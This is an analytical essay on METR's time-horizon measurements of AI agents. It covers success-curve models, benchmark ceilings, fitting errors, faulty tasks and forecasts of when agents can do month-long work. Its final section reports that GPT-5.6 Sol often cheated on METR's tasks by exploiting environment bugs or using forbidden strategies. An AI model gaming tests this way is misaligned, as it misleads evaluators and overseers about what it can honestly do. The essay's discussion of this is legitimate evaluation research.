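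The dates depend heavily on the shape of f. Suppose that ability grows identically in three cases, at a pace that now doubles the horizon every four months, starting from 12 hours in February 2026. Agents then reach 30 hours after 5 months in every case. If f stays straight, so that each further doubling adds as much difficulty as before, they reach one working month (167 hours) after another 10 months, in May 2027. If each doubling beyond 30 hours adds only half as much difficulty, they need another 5 months instead of 10 and get there around December 2026. If each adds twice as much, they need another 20 months and get there in March 2028.

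Which case applies depends partly on what kind of long task people have in mind. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that a month-long task could be a large pile of straightforward subtasks or something more like proving a tricky theorem. METR can choose how hard to make its new long tasks, but an extrapolated trend line already implies a difficulty for month-long tasks. In its January 2026 note, METR also points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most month-long work involves other people. It adds that without any tasks that include a human manager, there is no right answer to how much feedback an agent with a three-year horizon would need.

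### From a 50% horizon to a reliable one

Few people would hand over a month of work to an agent that fails half the time. The delay between an agent succeeding half the time at tasks of a given length and doing them reliably depends on how its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler shape than METR's. In his model an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it runs the same risk of failing in each minute of human work the task contains. This would happen if a task were a long chain of small steps, each of which could end the attempt. The success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon T₅₀ is its half-life:

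p(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The horizon for any other success rate q is

T₅₀ · ln(q) / ln(0.5)

In Ord's model, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes would therefore have an 80% horizon of 41 minutes, compared with 26 minutes on the logistic curve in the earlier example. The model also explains why a two-day task is harder than two separate one-day tasks. The agent must succeed on both days, so if it has a 50% chance on each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing the whole task. The model also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had the same doubling time, since halving the risk per minute doubles every horizon.

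The constant-hazard model has one parameter where METR's has two, and Ord judged that it fitted about as well. But it predicts 80% horizons about a third as long as 50% horizons, while Kwa and colleagues had found them to be a quarter to a sixth as long. Human success rates didn't fit the model either. People succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies roughly 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was more than 20%.

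Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more general curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve from survival analysis:

p(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis because of this result, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He now thought that agents do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse than he had predicted on shorter ones.

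Hamilton's data do not show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is right. Each curve fitted better than the other for seven AI models, and they give almost the same success rates in the middle of the range. They differ at high reliability, where Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does.

The table applies the three shapes to an agent with a 12-hour horizon, assuming that its horizon doubles every four months and that the curve keeps its shape. Under all three, the 50% horizon reaches one working month in 15 months.

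| Success curve | 80% horizon now | Success on a one-month task now | Months until the 80% horizon is one month | Months until the 99% horizon is one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 0.006% | 22 | 40 |
| Logistic, b = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 9% | 24 | 46 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 3% | 26 | 56 |

The choice of curve moves the 80% date by four months and the 99% date by sixteen. Measuring success rates near 99% would take far more tasks than METR has. METR estimated in its January note that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty.

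Part of the disagreement about 80% horizons comes from the spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes an agent's chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from its average success on random tasks of that length. The two differ at 80% because, when an agent is already likely to succeed, a harder task lowers its chance of success more than an easier one raises it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss puts the 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for random tasks, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes.

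The second definition is the useful one for somebody handing over work, but 0.8 minutes is probably too low. A statistician who works with METR replied that his model, using the same definition, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty. If ability grows in a straight line, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 or October 2030, depending on which of Moss's two definitions is used. The dispute therefore matters more to a forecast of reliable month-long work than the choice between the three curves.

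### Why a success curve can't show when agents fail

The success curve compares different tasks and doesn't show how the risk of failure changes during any one of them. Ord and Hamilton, however, read it as a description of what happens during a task. If the risk does fall as an agent works, an agent that gets through the first day without failing has a good chance of getting through the month, and long tasks are less difficult than they seem.

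An agent could have a constant hazard on every task, but a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate would be 45% on 4-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. With a single half-life, 45% at 4 hours would imply only 4% at 16 hours, so the hazard seems to have fallen even though it is constant on every task. At 16 hours, the agent fails nearly all the tasks with the 1-hour half-life, so its remaining successes come from the easier ones.

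Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. In November 2026, Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's logistic curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, given a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks. More data of the same kind would not show which is correct. A Weibull fit with k = 0.6 shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6.

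Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the hazard is constant. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds with twice the accumulated risk. If the hazard is constant, doubling a task's length doubles the accumulated risk, so an agent should be as likely to succeed twice on a 1-hour task as once on a 2-hour task. The matching single task is shorter than 2 hours if the hazard rises and longer if it falls.

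When Zhao applied this test to METR's runs, no AI model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the data from the first suite, the runs of all five frontier models suggested a hazard that rises at least part of the time. In the TH1.1 data, nine of ten frontier models showed the same pattern in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

The test also requires strong assumptions. Runs of a task must be independent, the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and a 2-hour task must behave like the first two hours of a longer one. If the last assumption fails, the apparent rise may only mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time, which would be a fact about f rather than about what happens during a run. Zhao suggests running agents on the same task at several lengths, which would distinguish these explanations.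 Until someone does this, Hamilton's comparison of k for people and AI models is weak evidence that people recover better from their mistakes, and forecasters should not assume that agents are less likely to fail in the later weeks of a month-long task than in the first.

A forecaster can extend the trend in 50% time horizons without knowing why agents fail more often on longer tasks, as long as the reason stays the same.

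### Measuring agents against people's success rates

People also fail more often on longer tasks, so under a fixed 50% threshold, AI may have to outperform the people it is compared with. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* bases its alternative measure on this argument. METR's logistic curve for its human participants gives them a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks, and the post extends the curve to month-long tasks, where it gets about 3%. (With a working month of 167 hours, the same curve gives about 7%.) If skilled people would succeed so rarely, an agent could match them long before it reached 50%.

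With a and b for each success curve, the length at which the agent's curve crosses the participants' is

crossing length = 2^((a_AI − a_human) / (b_AI − b_human))

On the first suite, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the human participants. The two curves crossed at 4.5 hours, so GPT-5 was more reliable than people on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones.

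Claude Opus 4.5's value could swing between 444 billion minutes and 36 minutes because the denominator is the difference between the two curves' b values, which can be close to zero. Its a is about 0.76 higher than the human curve's, but its b, at 0.40, is only 0.02 higher, so with these rounded figures the curves cross after about 38 doublings of one minute. If people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the human curve's b drops to 0.25, and the curves cross after 5.2 doublings.

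The 22% is probably too low. METR paid participants for up to 8 hours per task, so one would expect their time horizon to be around 8 hours, but the method METR uses for agents puts it at about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues call this artificially low. The researchers were trying to collect successful attempts, and their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Some participants lacked the expertise for the task or seem to have been interrupted or bored. A success rate measured this way depends on how long people were willing to persist as well as on what they could do.

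The argument still shows that a 50% horizon of one month differs from human-level performance at month-long tasks. It affects which milestone to choose, but gives no reason to change the date at which agents reach the 50% horizon. An exponential fit to the human-relative measure reached one month in December 2026, while the 50% horizon reached it in November 2030 in the same analysis. Most of that four-year gap depends on participants' success rates on long tasks, which METR did not set out to measure and which the post extrapolates far beyond the tasks anyone attempted.

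### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The same measure gives one reason to expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. AI models' b has drifted towards the human value, and once the two are equal the crossing length is infinite. A hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date, therefore suits this measure better than an exponential. In a statistical comparison that penalizes extra parameters, the hyperbola received 99% of the weight for human-relative horizons, whereas METR's 50% horizons favored the exponential by 55% to 45%. The comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and according to the post, the results are sensitive to which models are included. In the fit, AI overtakes METR's participants at every task length in September 2026. Assuming that people succeed on 80% of 16-hour tasks delays that date only to April 2027.

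METR's 50% horizon needs a different argument, because it equals 2^(a/b) and becomes infinite only if b falls to zero, which would mean that longer tasks are no harder than short ones. The post considers this unrealistic. METR's January note nevertheless says there is a good argument that an AI with fully general abilities would have an infinite horizon, and that growth must therefore become faster than exponential at some point. People who can plan a week's work can usually plan a month's, and if an agent learned to do the same, additional length might be little obstacle.

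In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, this is the claim that f levels off for long tasks. In that case, if an agent's ability grew steadily, the length of the tasks it could complete would grow at an increasing rate, and beyond some level of ability it could complete tasks of any length. Their fitted curve does not level off between 30 minutes and 30 hours, where it is close to straight. If f does level off, it does so for tasks longer than those METR has used, or errors in the estimated times of the longest tasks hide it.

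The past trend can't show which growth curve the time horizon will follow. Moss fitted four curves to the TH1.1 data, and all four fitted about equally well. On average, the exponential curve reached a one-month horizon in September 2028, and the quadratic curve, which keeps accelerating, reached it in November 2027. A curve that levels off almost never reached one month. The data ended with GPT-5.2. METR later measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which makes an early ceiling less likely. One of METR's researchers replied that the older models, back to GPT-2, would best fit an exponential or slightly faster curve, but when Moss added them, the four curves still fitted about equally well.

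This uncertainty matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon and the first doubling takes four months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one working month after 13 months, compared with 15 if the doubling time stays constant. After 40 months, the horizon becomes infinite under the first assumption but is still finite under the second. According to METR's note, changing how much harder each successive doubling is than the last in the forecasting group AI Futures' timelines model moves the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

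## Measuring an agent that solves most of the tasks

METR can measure an agent's horizon only if its suite contains both tasks the agent usually completes and tasks it usually fails. If an agent completes every task, the results show only that its horizon is longer than the longest task, or shorter than the shortest if it fails them all. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and the best agents of 2026 complete many of them. These agents have reached the suite's ceiling, where it can no longer put an upper bound on their horizons.

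### How one task can move a horizon by hours

Suppose a small suite has four tasks at each of six lengths: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. A mid-range agent completes all the 1-hour and 2-hour tasks, three of the 4-hour tasks, one of the 8-hour tasks and nothing longer. Its successes and failures are symmetrical around the midpoint of the logarithmic time scale, so METR's success curve crosses 50% there, at 5.7 hours. With one more success at 8 hours, the horizon would be 6.7 hours. With one fewer at 4 hours, it would be 4.8 hours.

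A stronger agent completes every task of up to 4 hours, three of the four 8-hour tasks and three of the four 16-hour tasks. Its horizon depends on how many of the four 32-hour tasks it completes. The table gives the horizon for each possible result, first with the slope b fitted to this agent's results, as METR does, and then with b held at 1.06, the value fitted when the agent completes two of the 32-hour tasks.

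| 32-hour tasks completed | Horizon, own slope | Horizon, slope held at 1.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 16 hours | 18 hours |
| 1 of 4 | 21 hours | 23 hours |
| 2 of 4 | 29 hours | 29 hours |
| 3 of 4 | 58 hours | 39 hours |
| 4 of 4 | about 470 hours | 56 hours |

If the agent has completed two tasks, one more failure lowers its horizon by 8 hours, while one more success raises it by 29 hours. A second additional success raises it to almost three months of one person's work, although the agent has never attempted a task longer than 32 hours.

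The upper side is so much wider because each failure that disappears makes the curve flatter as well as higher. In the example, b falls from 1.06 to 0.74 and then to 0.41 as the last failures at 32 hours disappear. A curve that flat doesn't fall to 50% until nearly four doublings beyond the longest task. On the lower side, the agent's successes on 16-hour tasks keep the horizon from falling much below 16 hours. If the agent completed all 24 tasks, the fit would have no finite answer.

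METR's real suite behaves in a similar way. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to something like 8 or 20. (His starting figure is probably the one from before the March 2026 correction, which brought it down to 12.)

### The intervals at the ceiling

The 95% interval for GPT-4's time horizon extends from about one doubling below the estimate to one doubling above it. The interval extends from 0.9 doublings below to 1.2 above for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 1.2 below to 2.5 above for Claude Opus 4.6. The lower end has stayed about one doubling below the estimate, while the upper end has moved much farther above it.

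In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so the shape of the fitted curve determines the upper end of the interval. The estimate for Mythos is therefore not more precise than the one for Opus 4.6, even though its interval is narrower.

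The bootstrap behind these intervals draws at random from TH1.1's roughly 80 task families, allowing repeats. Any given family is missing from about 37% of the resamples and appears at least twice in about a quarter of them. If a family contains some of an agent's few failures, leaving it out can make the horizon rise sharply, as in the last rows of the table, while including it twice counts those failures double and lowers the horizon by much less.

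Resampling cannot add tasks longer than the longest one in the suite. It also takes the recorded task lengths, the logistic curve and the scoring as given, including the scores of any runs in which an agent cheated without METR noticing.

METR also resamples separately for each agent, but agents tend to pass and fail the same tasks. An unusually easy suite therefore distorts the ratio between two agents' horizons less than it distorts either horizon. METR's January 2026 note says errors in comparisons between models are a bit smaller for this reason. So the overlap between the intervals for Opus 4.5 (about 3 to 12 hours) and Opus 4.6 (about 5 to 66 hours) is weak evidence that the two could be equally capable.

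A forecaster needs the ratio between two agents' horizons more than either horizon. METR could calculate an interval for this ratio directly by resampling the tasks, estimating both horizons from each resample, and dividing one by the other. The shared errors would cancel only in part, because the newest agent's horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks. An older agent fails nearly all of these, so they provide little information about its horizon.

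### A penalty that tilted the trend

The regularization mistake that METR corrected on March 3, 2026 shows how an error in the analysis can affect new agents more than old ones. METR's fit is supposed to maximize the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to an agent's record. The code instead maximized

C · log-likelihood − b²

with C set to 10. The second term made steep curves costly, so all the fitted curves came out slightly too flat. METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions explains that the corrected code keeps the penalty but sets C to 100,000, which leaves it with no practical effect.

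A flatter curve raises the horizon of a strong agent and lowers that of a weak one, because the curve must still predict the right total number of successes. For a strong agent, most tasks are shorter than the horizon. A flatter curve predicts more failures on those tasks, so it has to shift towards longer tasks to keep the total the same. In the example, lowering the stronger agent's b from 1.06 to 0.8 raises its horizon from 29 to 37 hours. For a weak agent, the curve shifts the other way. The mid-range agent's horizon stays at 5.7 hours whatever the slope, because its results are symmetrical.

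If the two hypothetical agents had come out a year apart, the correct curves would give a doubling time of 5.0 months and the flattened ones 4.4, even though the agents' performance and the tasks are the same in both cases. METR found the same pattern in its own data. The penalty had made the trend too steep by lowering the 50% horizons of weak models and raising those of strong ones. It had less effect on the models in between.

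### Other reasonable analyses

After finding this mistake, METR looked for other choices that might matter and found that the logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. For a task much shorter than the horizon, the curve may predict a 99.9% chance of success. Failing that task reduces the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for failing a task with a predicted 50% chance. A few careless mistakes on short tasks therefore flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon of an agent near the ceiling.

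METR demonstrated this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Among the models METR tested, this change substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6.

One remedy is to give all agents the same slope, so that only the horizon differs between them. A few failures on easy tasks or successes on hard ones then can't flatten a new agent's curve. In the hypothetical suite, holding the slope fixed reduces the horizon of an agent that completes all the 32-hour tasks from about 470 hours to 56. For Opus 4.6, a shared slope gives a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

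METR also capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, tried curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, and estimated success rates from nearby tasks without assuming any overall curve. Across these methods, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of the methods lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, while those of older models generally changed less.

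To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time, refitted each curve and predicted the results on the missing family. The shared slope gave the best predictions on both of METR's measures of error, which is a good reason to prefer it. But if newer agents' success rates fall more slowly with task length, a shared slope understates their horizons.

The choice of tasks made an even larger difference. Leaving out the public tasks, around 15% of the suite, changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that reduction came from removing the RE-Bench machine-learning problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0–50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time.

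Training on the public problems would explain this, but Anthropic, which makes both models, told METR it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. Opus 4.6 is also particularly good at other tasks that involve optimizing code. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the measured horizon. METR could just as reasonably have built its suite from private tasks alone, though that would not make 7 hours the true horizon.

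METR also estimated how noise in the human times affects the horizons. It found that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. It then added extra noise to the recorded lengths, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a noise-free horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. For models before Opus 4.5, the adjustment made little difference to 50% horizons. The extrapolation is unreliable, since adding as much noise as the data already contain raised the horizon of Opus 4.6 by anywhere from 0% to 150%. A simpler check, treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

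The table shows how these choices affect growth over one year. It compares each value for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, with the 60-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Most of the changes leave that 60-minute horizon roughly the same.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time over the year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected value | 12.0 hours | 3.3 months |
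| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours | 3.8 months |
| Shared slope | 8.3 hours | 3.9 months |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 4.1 months |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 4.2 months |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours | 5.0 months |

When the trend is measured from GPT-4 in March 2023, the doubling times span a narrower range, from 4.6 months in the first row to 5.4 in the last. All the alternatives slow the trend, but none brings the doubling time back to seven months. A forecaster could not add these corrections together, because they are not independent. The noise adjustment, for example, hardly changes the horizon once the slope is shared, and the last row is already at the bottom of METR's published interval.

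METR still considers the mix of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of analysis. That uncertainty extends further upwards than downwards. The table therefore gives reason to doubt that growth accelerated sharply in early 2026, but doesn't rule out that it did. At the upper end of METR's interval, 66 hours, the doubling time for the same year would be two months.

### Fourteen tasks in 2025

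*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, argues that the trend depended on too few tasks well before agents reached the ceiling. During 2025, the best horizons on METR's first suite rose from about one hour to more than four, but only 14 tasks in the suite were one to four hours long. Completing one or two more of them could noticeably lengthen an agent's horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed all six tasks between two and four hours, and these failures pulled the fitted curve below its actual success rates on shorter tasks. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests. According to the post, Anthropic had probably held back on training its models in cybersecurity because of the risk of misuse. If so, that policy affected the model's measured horizon.

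The post also argues that AI companies could raise their models' horizons deliberately or by accident. METR had published a description of each HCAST task, so a company could make or buy training problems on the same subjects. It could do this without having the chart in mind. OpenAI, for instance, openly aimed to improve its coding models at cybersecurity and machine-learning work.

A METR staff member who co-wrote the original paper conceded part of this, replying that the small number of tasks and their distribution were near the top of his list of reasons why people overrate time horizons. Other commenters replied that the exponential trend had six years of data behind it and did not depend on 14 tasks. That is a good defense of the long-run trend, but, as another commenter objected, the industry has changed so much that forecasters mainly need the recent rate, where the data were thinnest.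 METR's later results are more reassuring about the recent rate. On TH1.1, with 73 additional tasks, the time horizon grew by a factor of 5.3 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 5.2 on the first suite.

The post's further suspicion, that the logistic curve itself produces the exponential trend, holds up less well. Its evidence is that one can recover the trend from each model's overall success rate, without knowing which tasks the model passed. A METR employee replied by fitting a different, deliberately crude curve, and horizons still grew exponentially. Another commenter assumed no curve, estimated the success rate at each task length only from tasks of similar length, and got a similar trend with wider intervals. The METR employee said the trend is exponential because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length and models' overall scores have risen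 at a roughly steady rate.

This means small differences in score become large differences in horizon. One commenter gives overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models' horizons on the first suite were 94, 138 and 289 minutes. Another commenter compared success rates for each range of task lengths and judged Opus 4.5 to be one or two months ahead of the trend, whereas its published horizon put it four and a half months ahead. He attributed much of the difference to the curve fit.

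None of the replies resolves the worry about training, and METR's January note strengthens it. If a program can score a task, companies can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and is rewarded for success. To avoid overestimating how well agents do on real work, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' training problems, which METR acknowledges is hard. Comparing public with private tasks doesn't resolve the worry either, because training on a subject would help with both.

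An agent trained on cybersecurity contests becomes better at them, so its longer horizon can be correct for tasks of that kind. But a one-time gain from training on a new subject makes a trend fitted across the year of the gain too steep for the next year. Growth will continue at the fitted rate only if companies keep finding training gains of the same size, including on tasks that take weeks.

### Forecasting from a lower bound

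A figure of "at least 16 hours" is hard to fit into a trend line. The simplest solution is to drop it, but dropping every horizon estimated above 16 hours biases the trend downwards, because it keeps the agents whose estimates came out low by chance. Cutting off the data at a release date avoids this bias. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses data that stop at GPT-5.2, before the longest horizons, and gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. If the trend stays exponential, that means growth of between 26-fold and 90-fold over two years. This range is usable, but it excludes the newest agents' results.

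A better method is to treat the lower bound as censored data, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They know that such a patient survived at least five years, say, and they use that fact without inventing a date of death. For a time horizon, let μ be the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in hours that a trend predicts for the agent, and let σ be the typical scatter of METR's estimates around the trend, in doublings. The probability that METR's estimate comes out at 16 hours or more is then

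Φ((μ − log₂ 16)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Fitting a trend with censored data means choosing the line that makes the ordinary measurements and these probabilities jointly as high as possible.

Suppose one trend predicts a horizon of 24 hours for the new agent and a slower one predicts 12. The width of METR's interval for Mythos corresponds to a standard error of about 0.7 doublings, so σ = 0.75 leaves a little room for real differences between agents. An estimate of at least 16 hours then has a probability of 78% under the faster trend and 29% under the slower one, so such an estimate favors the faster trend by 2.7 to 1. If the forecaster treats this lower bound as an exact measurement of 16 hours, the result instead favors the slower trend by 1.2 to 1.

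The method still needs a realistic σ, because METR's interval goes down to 8.5 hours and treating 16 hours as a firm minimum for the agent's true horizon would overstate the evidence. A lower bound can only be evidence against trends that are too slow. "At least 16 hours" is as consistent with a true horizon of 200 hours as with one of 20, so a forecaster can't use it to determine how fast growth has become.

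Another option is to follow a stricter success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the Mythos result, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that agents have exhausted METR's suite only at 50% success, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, since the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is a little over an hour and METR has many tasks of that length. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would take more than a year to reach the 12 hours that the 50% horizon has already reached.

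But METR's present method loses much of this advantage because it fits a single curve to all the tasks, so results on the longest tasks also affect the 80% horizon. That is why the choice of method changed Opus 4.6's 80% horizon more than its 50% horizon. In its January note, METR recommends that anyone with a large enough task suite use a more flexible curve, which can bend but never rises as tasks get longer. At 95% success, failures are so rare that a few badly scored tasks could determine the result.

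Waiting for longer tasks would restore an upper limit, but Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update in November 2026, nine months after METR first measured Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, they double more than twice in that time. Lee suggested adding tasks of 40, 80, 160 hours and longer, and thought this would keep the suite useful for at least a couple more years. With the same doubling time, raising the limit from the present 30 hours to 160 would cover only about ten more months of progress. Covering two years would require tasks of around 1,900 hours, more than eleven months of one person's work.

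## How faulty tasks and cheating distort the newest results

Adding longer tasks helps only if an agent's recorded successes and failures on them are real. Some tasks are faulty, meaning that their instructions or scoring cause correct work to fail or incorrect work to pass. A few faulty tasks have little effect on an agent's horizon while it fails much of the suite anyway, but they have a large effect once it solves nearly everything else, because its horizon then depends on a handful of failures.

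### Why a constant share of faults matters more over time

Suppose that 10% of the tasks in a suite reject every solution. An agent that solves half of the sound tasks fails 45% of the suite through lack of ability and 10% because of faults, so faults cause 18% of its failures. An agent that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails only 4.5% of the suite through lack of ability, and faults cause 69% of its failures. If φ is the share of faulty tasks and q is the agent's success rate on sound ones, then

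share of failures due to faults = φ / (φ + (1 − φ)(1 − q))

| Success on sound tasks | Recorded success | Share of failures due to faults |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 80% | 72% | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 92% |

Between the last two rows, the agent cuts its real failures by four-fifths, but its recorded success rate rises by less than four percentage points.

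MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, followed this pattern. According to Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. If models lose the mark on every faulty question, those questions made up about 12% of GPT-3's failures and two-thirds of GPT-4.1's.

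### What faults do to the success curve

METR's success curve approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, so it makes no allowance for failures that have nothing to do with task length. A curve with an upper limit does:

p(t) = (1 − φ) · L(t), with L(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

L is METR's logistic curve, but it now describes success on sound tasks only. The earlier hypothetical agent had a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and b = 0.6. If 10% of tasks at every length are faulty, its recorded success rate falls to 80% at 12 minutes instead of 26, and to 50% at 99 minutes instead of 128. It never reaches 90%, even on the shortest tasks. Faulty tasks therefore distort a forecast more when it uses a stricter success rate, as Marcus suggests.

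Faults shorten every 50% horizon by the same 23%, and do not change the doubling time, if they are equally common at every task length and all agents have the same b. The measured growth rate changes if faults become more common as tasks get longer. Suppose an older agent's horizon lies among tasks without faults, while 20% of the tasks near the newest agent's horizon are faulty. With b = 0.6, the faults shorten the newest agent's recorded horizon by 0.85 of a doubling. If the agents are a year apart and horizons really double every four months, the recorded horizon doubles 2.15 times in that year instead of three, for an apparent doubling time of 5.6 months.

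These figures assume that METR can read the 50% point directly from success rates at each length. Fitting a curve with no upper limit adds another error, which can be in the opposite direction. In the previous section's suite of 24 tasks, the stronger agent completed two of the four 32-hour tasks and had a horizon of 29 hours. If a faulty task caused one of its two failures there, and the agent would have completed a sound version of that task, its horizon should be 58 hours.

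Now suppose that the 32-hour tasks are all sound but one of the 1-hour tasks is faulty. The agent has one more failure, yet its measured horizon rises from 29 to 64 hours because the failure flattens the fitted curve. Failures on short tasks had the same effect for Claude Opus 4.6. Capping the curve's success rate at 95% lowers the estimate from 64 to 36 hours.

The agent's results alone can't show what the limit should be, because careless mistakes on easy tasks, which are real failures, produce much the same pattern as faulty tasks. Somebody has to inspect the tasks. A successful human baseline is useful evidence because it shows that the scoring program accepts at least one solution. METR has this evidence for most of its short tasks but for few of its long ones, whose lengths it mostly estimated. Some of those estimates come from quality-check runs, which also show that a person can finish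 the task, whereas an expert's guess at how long the task takes does not.

### Passes that an agent did not earn

Scoring programs can also accept bad work, either because they check too little or because an agent cheats. If a share γ of tasks give a pass regardless of ability, the curve needs a lower limit as well:

p(t) = γ + (1 − φ − γ) · L(t)

With γ = 10% and no faults of the other kind, the hypothetical agent's horizon rises from 128 to 166 minutes. Unearned passes make up 18% of its successes on 128-minute tasks but 57% on 34-hour tasks, where it would otherwise rarely succeed. A weakness in the scoring may be no harder to exploit on a longer task, so unearned passes can persist at lengths where honest successes are very rare.

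In June, METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on TH1.1. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

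| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | How long are the tasks it completes honestly, given how often it cheats? |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | How does it perform in the runs where it doesn't cheat? |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given | How long are the tasks it passes by any means? |

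METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The lowest and highest are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, the standard rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had measured four months earlier. With a four-month doubling time, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would have been about 24 hours. A forecaster could therefore use the same runs as evidence of a slowdown, by citing the 11.3 hours, or of an acceleration, by citing the 71 hours.

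Counting cheating as success is the easiest choice to reject. Someone who wants a week of programming done has no use for an agent that passes without doing the work. The resulting estimate of 270 hours is also nine times the length of the longest task in the suite.

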